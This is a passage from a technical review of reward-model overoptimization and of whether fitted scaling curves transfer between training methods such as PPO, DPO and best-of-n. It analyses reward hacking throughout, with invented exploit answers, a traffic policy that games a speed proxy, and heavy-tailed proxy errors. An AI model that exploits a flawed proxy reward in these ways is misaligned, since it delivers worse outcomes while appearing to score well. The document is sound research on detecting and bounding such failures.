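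With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, one round peaks at 1.48 standard deviations of the gold reward. If every round added the same gain, ten rounds would reach 14.8 and a hundred would reach 148. Predicted win rates become impossible sooner. If the starting model wins 40 percent of comparisons and each round adds 15 points, the predicted win rate after five rounds is 115 percent.

Gao and colleagues warn that "this result can only hold up to some maximum value of k" and expect the curve to fail below some minimum distance. This minimum matters when many short rounds share a fixed total distance, but it doesn't explain the growing peak. At the peak, each round covers the same distance as a single run that stops at its own peak, and that distance can be well inside the measured range.

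The growth comes from keeping α and β constant, so that each new reward model yields as much improvement as the previous one. This has to stop once there is little left to improve. The formula also assumes that the distances of the rounds add up, but that affects only the peak's location, not its height. Mroueh's limit on reward doesn't rule out the growth, because the limit also rises in proportion to distance. A developer can't use measurements from the first round to predict how many rounds will pass before the gains shrink.

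### Sudden changes in behavior

Gao and colleagues suggest that if models become able to deliberately manipulate a reward model, phase changes may break the trends in their paper.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found sudden changes in much simpler systems, without any deliberate manipulation. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated settings (road traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game) and used reinforcement learning to train neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the networks became larger. Four of those five cases had a phase transition, where the behavior changed qualitatively and the true reward dropped sharply.

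In one traffic simulation, a neural network controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The true goal was to shorten commutes, but the proxy rewarded average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slightly slowed the traffic. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the cars on the ramp were stuck. There was little sign of this in the smaller networks' results, and Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends can't catch every such failure. They propose comparing a new model with a trusted one to detect unusual behavior, which doesn't require a fitted curve.

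These transitions happened as the networks grew, not as d increased. There are also only a few distinct strategies for controlling a few cars. A language model's average reward over many prompts may change more smoothly if different prompts reach their turning points at different times, but a single trick that works on every prompt could still cause an abrupt change.

An invented example shows how this can happen in training with a KL penalty. Suppose the starting model's answers have proxy rewards that are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and gold rewards that are on average half the proxy reward. One answer in a billion is an exploit, with a proxy reward of 20 and a gold reward of −5. Training with penalty strength λ reaches the exact solution, which weights each of the starting model's answers by exp(proxy reward/λ).

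| λ | d | Share of exploits | Gold reward | Straight line through the first two rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | under 0.0001% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.002% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.25 | 0.64 | 0.6% | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 2.14 | 23% | −0.75 | 1.51 |
| 0.8 | 4.47 | 97% | −4.83 | 3.16 |

For large λ, the gold reward is proportional to d, and any reasonable fit would predict that it keeps rising. At λ = 2, only about one answer in 50,000 is an exploit, so an evaluation on 256 prompts would almost certainly miss the exploit. Halving λ to 1 pushes the gold reward below its starting value. More measurements at λ = 2 or above would only make the researcher more confident in the straight-line fit.

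### A change of method is also an extrapolation

Applying a PPO curve to DPO is an extrapolation even if the DPO models lie at the same distances as the PPO models. A researcher who extrapolates in d can say how far the prediction goes, as with the 30 percent increase in the best-of-n test, and can measure models partway to see whether the errors are growing. Training methods have no numerical scale, so the researcher can't say how far DPO is from PPO, and there is no obvious halfway method on which to check the curve. Standard error bars don't account for the change of method either.

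In the example with the invented exploit, best-of-n reaches d = 3.16 at n = 60,000. Its gold reward would still be rising there, at about 2.1, because 60,000 attempts have only a 0.006 percent chance of containing an exploit. Under the exact solution with the KL penalty, the gold reward is already below zero at d = 2.14. A researcher could measure best-of-n perfectly over this whole range and learn nothing about the collapse under the other method. Real training also differs from the exact solution. PPO, for example, can reinforce an exploit only after sampling it, so it might find the exploit much later than the exact solution suggests, or never.

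Scaling-law studies give mixed evidence on whether a fitted curve still holds after a categorical change, such as a different training method. When Pearce and Song trained tiny models under four learning-rate schemes, the exponent for the best model size varied only from 0.46 to 0.58. Excluding embedding parameters from the model size changed it from 0.49 to 0.74, so how they counted parameters mattered more than the training scheme. This is a reason for caution when using KL divergence as the axis, because Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and PPO consume it very differently.

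Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups that had trained models on some of the same text and tested them on the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one group's results followed a clean curve and the other's changed direction. The groups differed in details such as model architecture and the number of answer choices. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding that loss continues to predict capability across changes in architecture, scale and tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stay the same.

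A fitted relation can hold across several large changes and fail after one that looks minor. We can infer little about whether the PPO curve holds for DPO from the fact that it holds for different reward model sizes, because DPO removes the reward model altogether instead of changing its size.

Researchers can put some of the differences between methods on a numerical scale. PPO trains entirely on fresh answers from the current model, and standard DPO uses none, so an experiment could vary the share of fresh answers from 0 to 100 percent and refit the curve at each step. If the curve's shape changed steadily, researchers could treat that part of the change as an ordinary extrapolation and check it at intermediate points. They could not do this for the separate reward model, which a method either uses or doesn't.

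## Arguments that two methods should share a curve

PPO and DPO differ in many ways, but both aim to maximize reward minus a KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues derive the losses of DPO, IPO and SLiC from the exact solution to that problem. They don't use the shared objective to justify reusing the PPO curve, but it is the most promising justification available.

The argument would be that PPO with a KL penalty and DPO optimize the same objective, so they arrive at the same model for each penalty strength λ. The gold reward depends only on the final model, and KL divergence measures that model's distance from the starting model in the same way for both methods. A curve in d that holds for PPO must therefore hold for DPO. If all of this were true, even α and β would carry over, and a developer could apply a training limit from PPO runs to DPO without testing it there.

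### One optimum for each reward function

Let q(y) be the starting model's probability of answer y, p(y) the trained model's, and r(y) the reward. Training should maximize the average of r under p, minus λ times the KL divergence of p from q. Let Z be the average of exp(r/λ) over the starting model's answers, and define a new distribution b by

b(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/λ)/Z.

Solving for the reward gives r(y) = λ log(b(y)/q(y)) + λ log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

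(average reward) − λ KL(p, q) = λ log Z − λ KL(p, b).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on p. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when p equals b, so b is the only optimum.

The identity also implies that a model whose objective is ε below the best possible value lies exactly ε/λ nats from b. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for a fixed KL budget. Any method that stays within the budget and comes within ε of the best average reward produces a model within ε/λ nats of the optimum, where λ is the penalty strength that matches the budget. These results support the argument because they mean that all good optimizers of one reward function produce nearly the same model.

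But PPO and DPO don't optimize the same reward function. PPO uses the scores of a trained reward model. In DPO, the reward is implicit in the language model's probabilities, and only the preference pairs constrain it. The two rewards would match, up to a constant for each prompt, if the data determined the reward of every possible answer to that extent and both methods fitted the data perfectly, but real datasets compare only a tiny share of the possible answers.

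### Many optima from finite data

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the shortage of data can leave the direct methods with infinitely many optima. In a version of their example, a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 45, 45 and 10 percent. The data contain only two comparisons, in which one person preferred A to B and another preferred B to A. Nobody rated C. DPO's loss is then lowest when the margin between A and B is zero, whatever the probability of C.

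| Probabilities of A, B and C | DPO loss per comparison | KL from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 0.5%, 0.5%, 99% | 0.69 | 2.22 |

All three models are optimal and have the same loss, but if C is a terrible answer, the gold reward falls sharply from the first row to the last.

The general proof works the same way. Each comparison constrains only the difference between two answers' log-ratios. One can often lower the probabilities of answers in the data without changing any of those differences, then give the freed probability to an answer outside the data. Long answers have so many variants that an unseen one practically always exists.

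The conflicting labels are there to give DPO's loss a minimum, because when all the labels agree, the loss keeps falling as the margin widens. IPO's loss has a minimum even without conflicting labels. With a single comparison between A and B, it is zero whenever the margin is 1, however much probability C receives.

In a toy problem with one preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data during training, while the preferred sequence became less likely.

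A separate reward model trained on the same comparisons would have just as little information about C. But once trained, it gives C a definite score, so the penalized objective has a single optimum. PPO can also sample C and receive its score. DPO's loss has many minima, and which one the network approaches depends on its architecture, starting point and training details. The formula for the optimum is the same for both methods, but the reward in it differs.

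The 2024 experiments provide a rough check of whether the three direct methods reach the same optimum for each λ. If they did, they would end at the same KL divergence, but IPO generally ended at a lower KL divergence than the other two.

### The route to the optimum

The next premise is that the gold reward depends only on the optimum. The 2022 PPO curve is a poor example of this, because Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in their main runs. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always gives the answer with the highest proxy reward, and the curve describes models that have not yet reached that optimum.

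Those models were not optimal, even among models at the same KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty, PPO reached higher proxy rewards without a larger KL divergence. The gold reward did not measurably improve, which suggests that being closer to the optimum made little difference to the quantity that matters.

Best-of-n allows a stronger test, because it also approximates the penalized optimum. Yang and colleagues proved this for very long answers under the simplifying assumptions that the model draws each token independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum over tokens. As answers get longer and n grows exponentially with their length, best-of-n and the optimum with the same KL budget become equivalent. In one example with a three-token vocabulary and ten-token answers, best-of-n came very close to the optimum with n = 3.

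Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. They proved that the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by the answer's length, goes to zero. They also found that for a single choice in which no two answers tie, the match is exact only when the rewards follow a reversed exponential distribution, which has a maximum and a tail extending downward.

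The match is close but not exact when rewards are normally distributed. The table gives the average gain in proxy reward in this case, in standard deviations.

| n | KL (nats) | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from the optimum at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Best-of-n achieves at least 90 percent of the possible gain in each row. Mroueh also gives a guarantee for finite n when rewards are bounded, but it is too loose to be useful. With rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 1, its upper bound on the difference between the two distributions is more than 12 nats, although neither can be more than 0.5 nats from the starting model.

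If the optimum alone determined the curve, best-of-n should therefore have nearly the right one, and its curve in 2022 had the quadratic form. The shared-objective argument would then be a reason to use the quadratic form for DPO, and to treat the logarithmic form as a sign that PPO had not solved the problem well. PPO did use far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Yang and colleagues note that best-of-n often beats more elaborate reinforcement learning methods in practice, which couldn't happen if those methods reached the optimum.

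Someone defending the argument could reply that the theorems don't apply to real models. The theorems assume rewards that add up token by token, which excludes a rare exploit that depends on the whole answer. Two models that are close on each token can still differ a good deal over a long answer. This reply is fair, but it also weakens the argument that DPO and PPO should share a curve, which no closeness theorem supports.

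How a policy reaches a given KL divergence can matter even between versions of PPO. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) modified PPO to avoid text unlike the reward model's training data. The reward model also learns to predict the next token in that data. When the language model picks a token that would almost never occur there, training assigns that choice the lowest possible value. The modified method kept improving the gold reward at KL divergences where PPO with an ordinary KL penalty had already overoptimized.

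They also tested why unfamiliar text is a problem. They paired answers produced during training with the starting model's answers to the same prompts, and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one. The two agreed on 76 percent of pairs when the answers contained only familiar tokens, and on 58 percent when they contained unfamiliar ones. These results show that two models at the same KL divergence can have very different gold rewards, depending on how training changed them. They don't refute the claim that methods with the same objective share a curve, because the modified method has a different objective.

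### Whether a nat means the same thing for both methods

The last premise is that KL divergence puts both methods on a common scale. For best-of-n, the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives only an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues also prove that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely answer. At n = 1,000, this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if no answer has a probability above about one in 20 million.

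Paragraph-length answers usually meet this condition, but short ones don't. If the highest-scoring answer to a prompt has a probability of 1 percent, the true divergence never exceeds log 100, or 4.6 nats, however large n is. Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate that also uses the starting model's probability of the selected answer. They couldn't prove that its average never falls below the true value, but the results of tens of thousands of random tests were consistent with that claim.

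Researchers estimate the divergence of trained models by sampling answers, so rare answers can distort the estimate. Suppose a trained model gives a strange answer 1 percent of the time, and the starting model's probability of giving it was e^(−300). That answer adds almost 3 nats to the true divergence. A sample of 256 answers has an 8 percent chance of missing it, which would make the estimate about 3 nats too low.

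An average over prompts also hides how a method distributes its KL divergence. Best-of-n diverges by about the same amount on every prompt, while the penalized optimum diverges more where rewards vary more. For example, if rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half, a penalized optimum that averages 5 nats has 1 nat on the first half and 9 on the second. Best-of-n with the same average would have about 5 on each. A reward model that fails beyond 7 nats would therefore fail for the penalized optimum on the second half of the prompts, but not for best-of-n.

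KL divergence can also grow with no change in reward. If training makes every answer begin with a harmless phrase that used to open one answer in a thousand, it adds 6.9 nats, more than best-of-n produces at n = 1,000. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, calculated a more extreme case for a real reward model. They searched for high-scoring token sequences and found one so unlikely under the language model that using it 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats. Doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

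The logarithmic form can carry over despite some mismatches of scale. If DPO always needed c times the distance that PPO needs for the same change in gold reward, its curve would be (d/c)(α − β log(d/c)). This has the same form, with β/c in place of β and (α + β log c)/c in place of α, though the coefficients and the location of the peak would differ. But c would have to be the same at every distance, and waste such as the harmless phrase adds a fixed amount to the KL divergence instead of multiplying d by a constant.

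### A ceiling that applies to every method

Theory does support one conclusion that holds for any training method, which is Mroueh's limit on how fast the reward can rise. For normally distributed rewards, we can derive it from the identity at the beginning of the section. Since λ KL(p, b) is never negative, every model p with a KL divergence of K satisfies

average reward ≤ λK + λ log Z,

whatever method produced it. Suppose the rewards of the starting model's answers are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average of exp(r/λ) is then exp(μ/λ + σ²/(2λ²)), so

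gain ≤ λK + σ²/(2λ).

This holds for every positive λ, so we can choose the one that makes the right side smallest. That is λ = σ/√(2K), which makes both terms equal to σ√(K/2) and gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

Since d is the square root of K, the ceiling is a straight line in d with slope σ√2. At K = 10 nats, no method can raise the average reward by more than 4.5 standard deviations. The same proof works for the gold reward if it is also normally distributed.

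The ceiling explains why many measured curves rise roughly in proportion to d at first. It doesn't determine how they fall, because a curve can satisfy it by rising and then collapsing or by staying flat. If the proxy and gold rewards are jointly normal and positively correlated, the gold reward of the penalized optimum keeps rising linearly with d. The coefficient β therefore has to come from something other than the ceiling.

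Mroueh assumes the decline, by supposing that the proxy overestimates the gold reward by at least a constant δ times a KL divergence. The ceiling on the gold reward then becomes σ√(2K) minus δ times that divergence. This divergence is measured for the model that would be optimal for the gold reward, while K is measured for a different model. If the two divergences are equal, the ceiling is d(σ√2 − δd), which is the quadratic form. However, Mroueh derived it for penalized reinforcement learning, and Gao and colleagues had fitted reinforcement learning with a logarithm. It is also only a ceiling, and a different assumption about the overestimate would give it a different shape.

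### A ceiling set by the preference data

Aouad and colleagues add a second limit, which depends on the number of comparisons M. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. A dataset of M comparisons mentions at most 2M answers and says nothing about the rest. The best anyone can do is pick the best relevant answer among those mentioned, of which there are about 2pM at most. The expected maximum of N normal rewards is at most σ√(2 log N) above their mean, and a similar calculation gives

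gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

They also construct datasets and proxies that come within a constant factor of this limit, so the gain scales as √min(log M, K). Noisy labels change the constant but not the scaling.

This result is unusually relevant to DPO because the upper limit applies however the method uses the comparisons, with or without a separate reward model. It also suggests a KL budget that doesn't depend on the training method, since more divergence can't raise the upper limit once K exceeds roughly log(pM). However, p is idealized and would be hard for a developer to measure. For the 92,000 pairs in the 2024 study, the two limits cross at about 12 nats if p is 1 and at about 5 nats if p is 0.001. The model also treats rewards as independent across answers, whereas real reward models generalize from one answer to similar ones.

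To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward reached under best-of-n and under exponential tilting. Tilting weights each of 8,192 sampled answers in proportion to exp(proxy reward/λ), which approximates the penalized optimum without training a language model. Each fit used ten proxies.

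With the 0.6B proxy and noiseless labels, the statistical test could not separate √(log M) from plain log M. When noise changed a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better. The two functions are hard to tell apart because log M rises only from 6.4 to 12.6 in this experiment. Over that range, a straight line in log M matches √(log M) to within about 2 percent of the total rise in √(log M).

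For the larger proxies, 1.7B and 4B, the derived form did fit better than log M when the labels were noiseless, under both methods and by more than chance would explain. At 4B under tilting, for example, its R² was 0.970, against 0.963 for log M. With noisy labels at 1.7B, there was again no clear difference under tilting.

The fits were about equally good for best-of-n and tilting, so two optimization methods both followed a form that theory had predicted. But the methods are similar, since both choose among the same 8,192 answers from an unchanged model. Tilting also can't exceed log 8,192, or 9 nats, while the PPO plots of Coste and colleagues extend to 150. PPO and DPO change the network itself, so an update for one prompt also affects answers to others. Aouad and colleagues list policy training as future work. They also tested only how the height of the peak depends on M, not the curve's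 shape on either side of it.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The √(2K) ceiling depends on the rewards having thin tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare. Errors are heavy-tailed when the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, some models have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but no more gold reward than the starting model.

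A policy can raise its average proxy reward with little KL divergence by very occasionally producing answers with enormous errors in their proxy reward. Suppose the chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³ for t above 1. Raising the share of answers that score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 200 raises the average proxy reward by about 7.5 points, with a KL divergence of 0.07 nats. Raising the share that score above a million to five in a million gives the same increase with a divergence of only 0.00014 nats. If rewards were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.07 nats could raise the average by at most 0.4 standard deviations.

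In this situation, the shared-objective argument fails at its first step because Z is infinite for every λ, so the optimum b doesn't exist. Limiting d wouldn't help either, because the damage can occur at any distance. Kwa and colleagues prove only that such models exist, not that training would find one.

By contrast, they prove that overoptimization doesn't occur if the errors are thin-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit. In that case, the gold reward grows without bound as the penalty shrinks. Neither case produces the hump that Gao and colleagues measured.

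Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case is realistic. Scores on 16,000 answers written by a language model looked approximately normal, while one set of scores on random tokens was ambiguous. They conclude that the errors are probably thin-tailed, and that the gold reward fell in the 2022 experiments because the proxy's errors were not independent of quality. The answers the proxy overrated most may also have been bad in other ways. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

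If that dependence holds, the shape of the decline reflects how errors and quality are related among the answers a method reaches. PPO finds those answers by sampling and scoring them, while DPO moves toward them without scoring them. There is no theoretical reason to expect the relation to be the same for both methods.

### What would justify carrying a result over

Other sciences face the same difficulty when they apply results from animals to people, or from one population to another. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses it in *Across the Boundaries* (2008) as the extrapolator's circle. To justify applying a result to a new case, we need to know that the two cases are similar in the relevant ways. But if we have to study the new case thoroughly to find that out, we no longer need the old result. For example, a developer who had to measure a full DPO curve to show that the PPO curve applies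 could simply use the DPO curve.

Steel replies that partial knowledge of the new case can be enough. If researchers know the mechanism behind the original result, they can limit their comparison of the two cases to the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. They can often focus on late stages, because any earlier difference that affects the outcome must also show up there.

For DPO, one such stage is the model's drift toward a particular kind of text. Dai and colleagues found that the number of unfamiliar tokens per answer rose sharply as ordinary PPO methods overoptimized. A researcher could count unfamiliar tokens in answers from a few DPO models, using a next-token predictor trained on the preference data, without any gold rewards. A similar rise would make a similar decline in gold reward more plausible. It would not support the logarithmic form, because nobody has found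 a mechanism that implies a logarithm.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, state precise conditions for such a transfer. They ask whether a causal effect measured by experiment in one population can be inferred for another that can only be observed. Researchers draw a diagram of the causes, mark where the populations may differ, and apply a set of rules to determine whether the transfer is valid and which measurements it requires. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give a criterion for deciding this from any such diagram. The result depends on the assumptions in the diagram, so researchers can accept an invalid transfer if the diagram is wrong.

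The simplest valid way to transfer a curve is to reweight its results for a different mix of prompts. Suppose PPO at d = 3 raises the gold reward by 1.0 on short questions and by 0.2 on long ones, and the original prompts were half of each. The average gain is then 0.6. If another developer uses the same method and models but has 80 percent long questions, the predicted gain is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. This works because only the mix of prompts differs, and the effect on each type stays the same.

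Switching from PPO to DPO changes the effect itself, so reweighting the prompts can't correct for it. Transferring the curve would require a measurable property of the trained model such that models with the same value have the same expected gold reward, whichever method produced them. Reusing a curve in d assumes that d is such a property, but the results of Dai and colleagues are evidence against this even within the PPO family. The proxy score came closer in 2022, when best-of-n and PPO looked more alike if compared by proxy score, but DPO doesn't have one. A researcher could still score DPO's answers with a separately trained reward model and check whether the gold reward follows that score as it does for PPO.

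## Studies that fit one form to several training methods

Theory leaves open whether PPO and DPO should share a curve, but there is some evidence from experiments in which researchers fitted several training methods in the same way. Most of these experiments measure loss or accuracy instead of gold reward. They can still show whether methods tend to share a functional form, its exponents, or only the curve's direction.

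### A sigmoid for reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared recipes for training models to reason. A recipe combines a loss function with choices such as batch size and numerical precision. Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems, and a program rewarded correct answers. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training. The pass rate is the average share of correct answers in 16 attempts at each problem. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

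They fitted each recipe's pass rates with a sigmoid in the compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

Research on pretraining normally uses a power law, which here would be A − D/C^B. Khatri and colleagues rejected it because it predicted the ceiling badly. In their longest run (100,000 GPU-hours), the pass rate leveled off near 0.65. A power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score, and starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered it to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. When C is much larger than C_mid, the sigmoid turns into a power law with the same exponent, so the two forms differ mainly in the earlier part of a run, which is the part a researcher has when trying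 to predict the rest.

To test the sigmoid, the researchers usually fitted the first half of a run and predicted the second half. Stable recipes followed the predictions closely. But any curve with roughly the right ceiling would have passed this test, because the second half of a long run contains little of the gain. With the published coefficients for the largest batch size (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the curve reaches 93 percent of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 percent at 100,000.

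The coefficients differed between recipes. Using 32-bit precision in the model's final layer raised the ceiling A from 0.52 to 0.61, and changing the loss function also raised it. Other choices, such as how to normalize rewards, mostly affected how fast a run approached its ceiling. Three repeats of one recipe gave values of A that differed by at most 0.015, so the researchers treated differences below 0.02 as noise. By that standard, the effect of a choice depended on the rest of the recipe. Undoing one choice at a time in their best recipe barely changed the ceiling, even when the choice was the precision or the loss function.

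Some recipes didn't follow a sigmoid for long. One used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After about 6,000 GPU-hours, it became unstable and its performance declined, as more answers hit the length limit. A sigmoid with A above R₀ can only rise, so it can't describe this decline. The shared form therefore applies to recipes that stay stable, and a developer may have to run a recipe for a long time to find out whether it stays stable.

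### Other forms for the same kind of run

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid with a simpler form in which performance rises linearly with log C. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 48,000 math problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both forms to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

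Over the first 200 steps, the two forms were often almost indistinguishable, with an average R² above 0.99. After that, the math run followed the straight line more closely, while the run with added coding problems leveled off as the sigmoid predicted. Both runs used the same algorithm and starting model, so the better form differed even within one training method. There was only one run of each kind, so this difference could be due to chance, but a good fit to the first 200 steps was not a reliable way to choose between the forms. Predictions were also more accurate on math benchmarks than on coding and planning benchmarks.

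Cheng and colleagues then derived both forms from a simplified model of how training changes a language model's choice of reasoning strategy. Each form is a good approximation over a short enough stretch of training. Because the derivation supports both, a researcher can't use it to decide which one to extrapolate.

A third candidate is an exponential approach to a plateau, which *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) fits to rewards from four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives a more general curve, that of a damped oscillator, which reduces to the simple exponential when the damping is strong. According to the same paper, the simple exponential can't reproduce a slow start because it rises fastest at the beginning.

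The 2025 GRPO study also proposes a stopping rule, based on its finding that training beyond about 80 percent of one pass through the data brings negligible gains. That rule would have stopped Khatri and colleagues' training far too early. One pass took roughly 1,500 GPU-hours in their experiments, and by then the fitted curve for their standard recipe had made only about a quarter of its eventual gain. Both groups describe rewards that rise and level off, but they used different models and data.

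### Three ways of fine-tuning

*When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of adapting a pretrained model to translation and summarization. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices that it adds to them. Prompt tuning trains only a short sequence of vectors placed before the input.

The researchers considered two forms for how the loss depends on the amount of fine-tuning data D and another factor X, such as model size. The additive form, A/X^a + B/D^b + E, is the Chinchilla law applied to fine-tuning. Under this form, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. Under the multiplicative form, A/(X^a D^b) + E, extra data lowers the loss by a smaller absolute amount for larger models. The researchers averaged three runs at each setting and held out the largest settings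 for testing.

On English-German translation, the multiplicative form had an average held-out error of 0.0048 when model size varied, compared with 0.0079 for the additive form. When the amount of pretraining data varied, the errors were 0.0068 and 0.0069, respectively. The multiplicative form had the lower error in five of the eight combinations of method and factor. Zhang and colleagues adopted it for all three methods. That choice is reasonable because the form also has one fewer coefficient, but the evidence for it is modest.

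The exponents differed between methods. Full fine-tuning generally had a much larger data exponent than LoRA or prompt tuning, so it benefited more from additional examples. The curves therefore cross, and the best method depends on the task and the amount of data. One weakness of the comparison is that, for English-German, the researchers fine-tuned the full model on 100,000 to 4.5 million examples but used only 8,000 to 100,000 for the other two methods. If the true curve bends, the fitted exponent will differ between those ranges even for a single method.

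Another limitation is that the held-out tests extended the amount of fine-tuning data by only 11 to 25 percent. They doubled model size, from 8 to 16 billion parameters, and at the larger size the law's predictions were sometimes far off, especially for LoRA and prompt tuning on English-Chinese. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to unstable pretraining of the 16-billion-parameter model and to having only four smaller sizes to fit.

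### Do optimizers share exponents?

An optimizer is the rule that turns each batch's gradients into changes to the model's parameters. AdamW has long been standard for language models, but newer optimizers such as Muon often reach the same loss with less compute. If Muon saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, its curve of loss against compute is slightly lower than AdamW's but has the same exponent. If that fraction changes with scale, the exponents probably differ.

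Published results conflict on how much Muon improves on AdamW. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one finding that Muon matched AdamW with 52 percent of the compute at large scale, and another that the advantage fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) supports a shared exponent. It fits a pure power law in compute to AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon, and finds an exponent of about 0.05 for each. Muon needed 1.55 times less compute to reach the same loss (confidence interval 1.49 to 1.63). But an exponent this small has to be measured very precisely. That saving corresponds to a loss only 2.2 percent lower, and a difference of 0.005 between two exponents would change the loss by about the same amount if compute increased a hundredfold.

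*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fits a separate Chinchilla law, L = E + A/N^p + B/T^q, to each optimizer. The exponent for model size, p, is 0.156 for AdamW and 0.186 for Muon, and the exponent for data, q, is 0.280 for AdamW and 0.207 for Muon. The paper extrapolates these laws to predict that Muon will do worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. With the published coefficients and 20 tokens per parameter, the predicted losses are 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW. The difference of 0.002 is smaller than the typical error of either fit on its own data (0.005 and 0.003), so the predicted reversal has little support.

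Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) explain why separate fits are so unreliable in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*. They compared five optimizers in more than 250 training runs, with models from 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. In their separate fits, p was 0.49 for AdamW and 0.40 for Muon, which reverses the order in the 2025 study. When they refitted each law with one run removed at a time, AdamW's coefficient A averaged about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 4,600. A varies this much because a larger A can almost exactly offset a larger p over the measured range.

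Their alternative is to fit all five coefficients to AdamW alone, then keep them fixed for the other optimizers. Each of the other optimizers gets only two factors of its own, one multiplying the parameter count N and the other the amount of training data T. In one family of models, those trained with Muon performed as if they had 2.08 times as much data and 0.96 times as many parameters as with AdamW. On another family and dataset, the data factor was 1.41, so these factors depended on the setting.

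To test this, Volkova and colleagues fitted models below 1 billion parameters and predicted the loss at 1.5 billion. Sharing the exponents cut the squared error by more than half compared with separate fits. This held-out result supports carrying coefficients from one method to another, but it doesn't establish that the exponents are equal. A law with fewer free coefficients can predict better because it fits less noise. On the runs used for fitting, the shared law's error for Muon was about 27 times that of the separate fit, which suggests the shared exponents are somewhat wrong.

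Their theory also predicts different exponents for different optimizers. For a simplified quadratic loss, switching from ordinary to accelerated gradient descent raises the exponent on the number of steps by 1. They reconcile this with the shared law by assuming that raising a theoretical loss to some power gives the measured loss, and that this power differs between optimizers.

Tuning can also create or hide differences between training methods. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses one form to describe how the best learning rate falls with model size, but the exponent is −0.52 for AdamW and about −0.42 for Muon. A researcher who tuned Muon on a small model and then followed AdamW's rule for a model 100 times larger would use a learning rate about 37 percent too low. This might make Muon's advantage appear to fade with scale.

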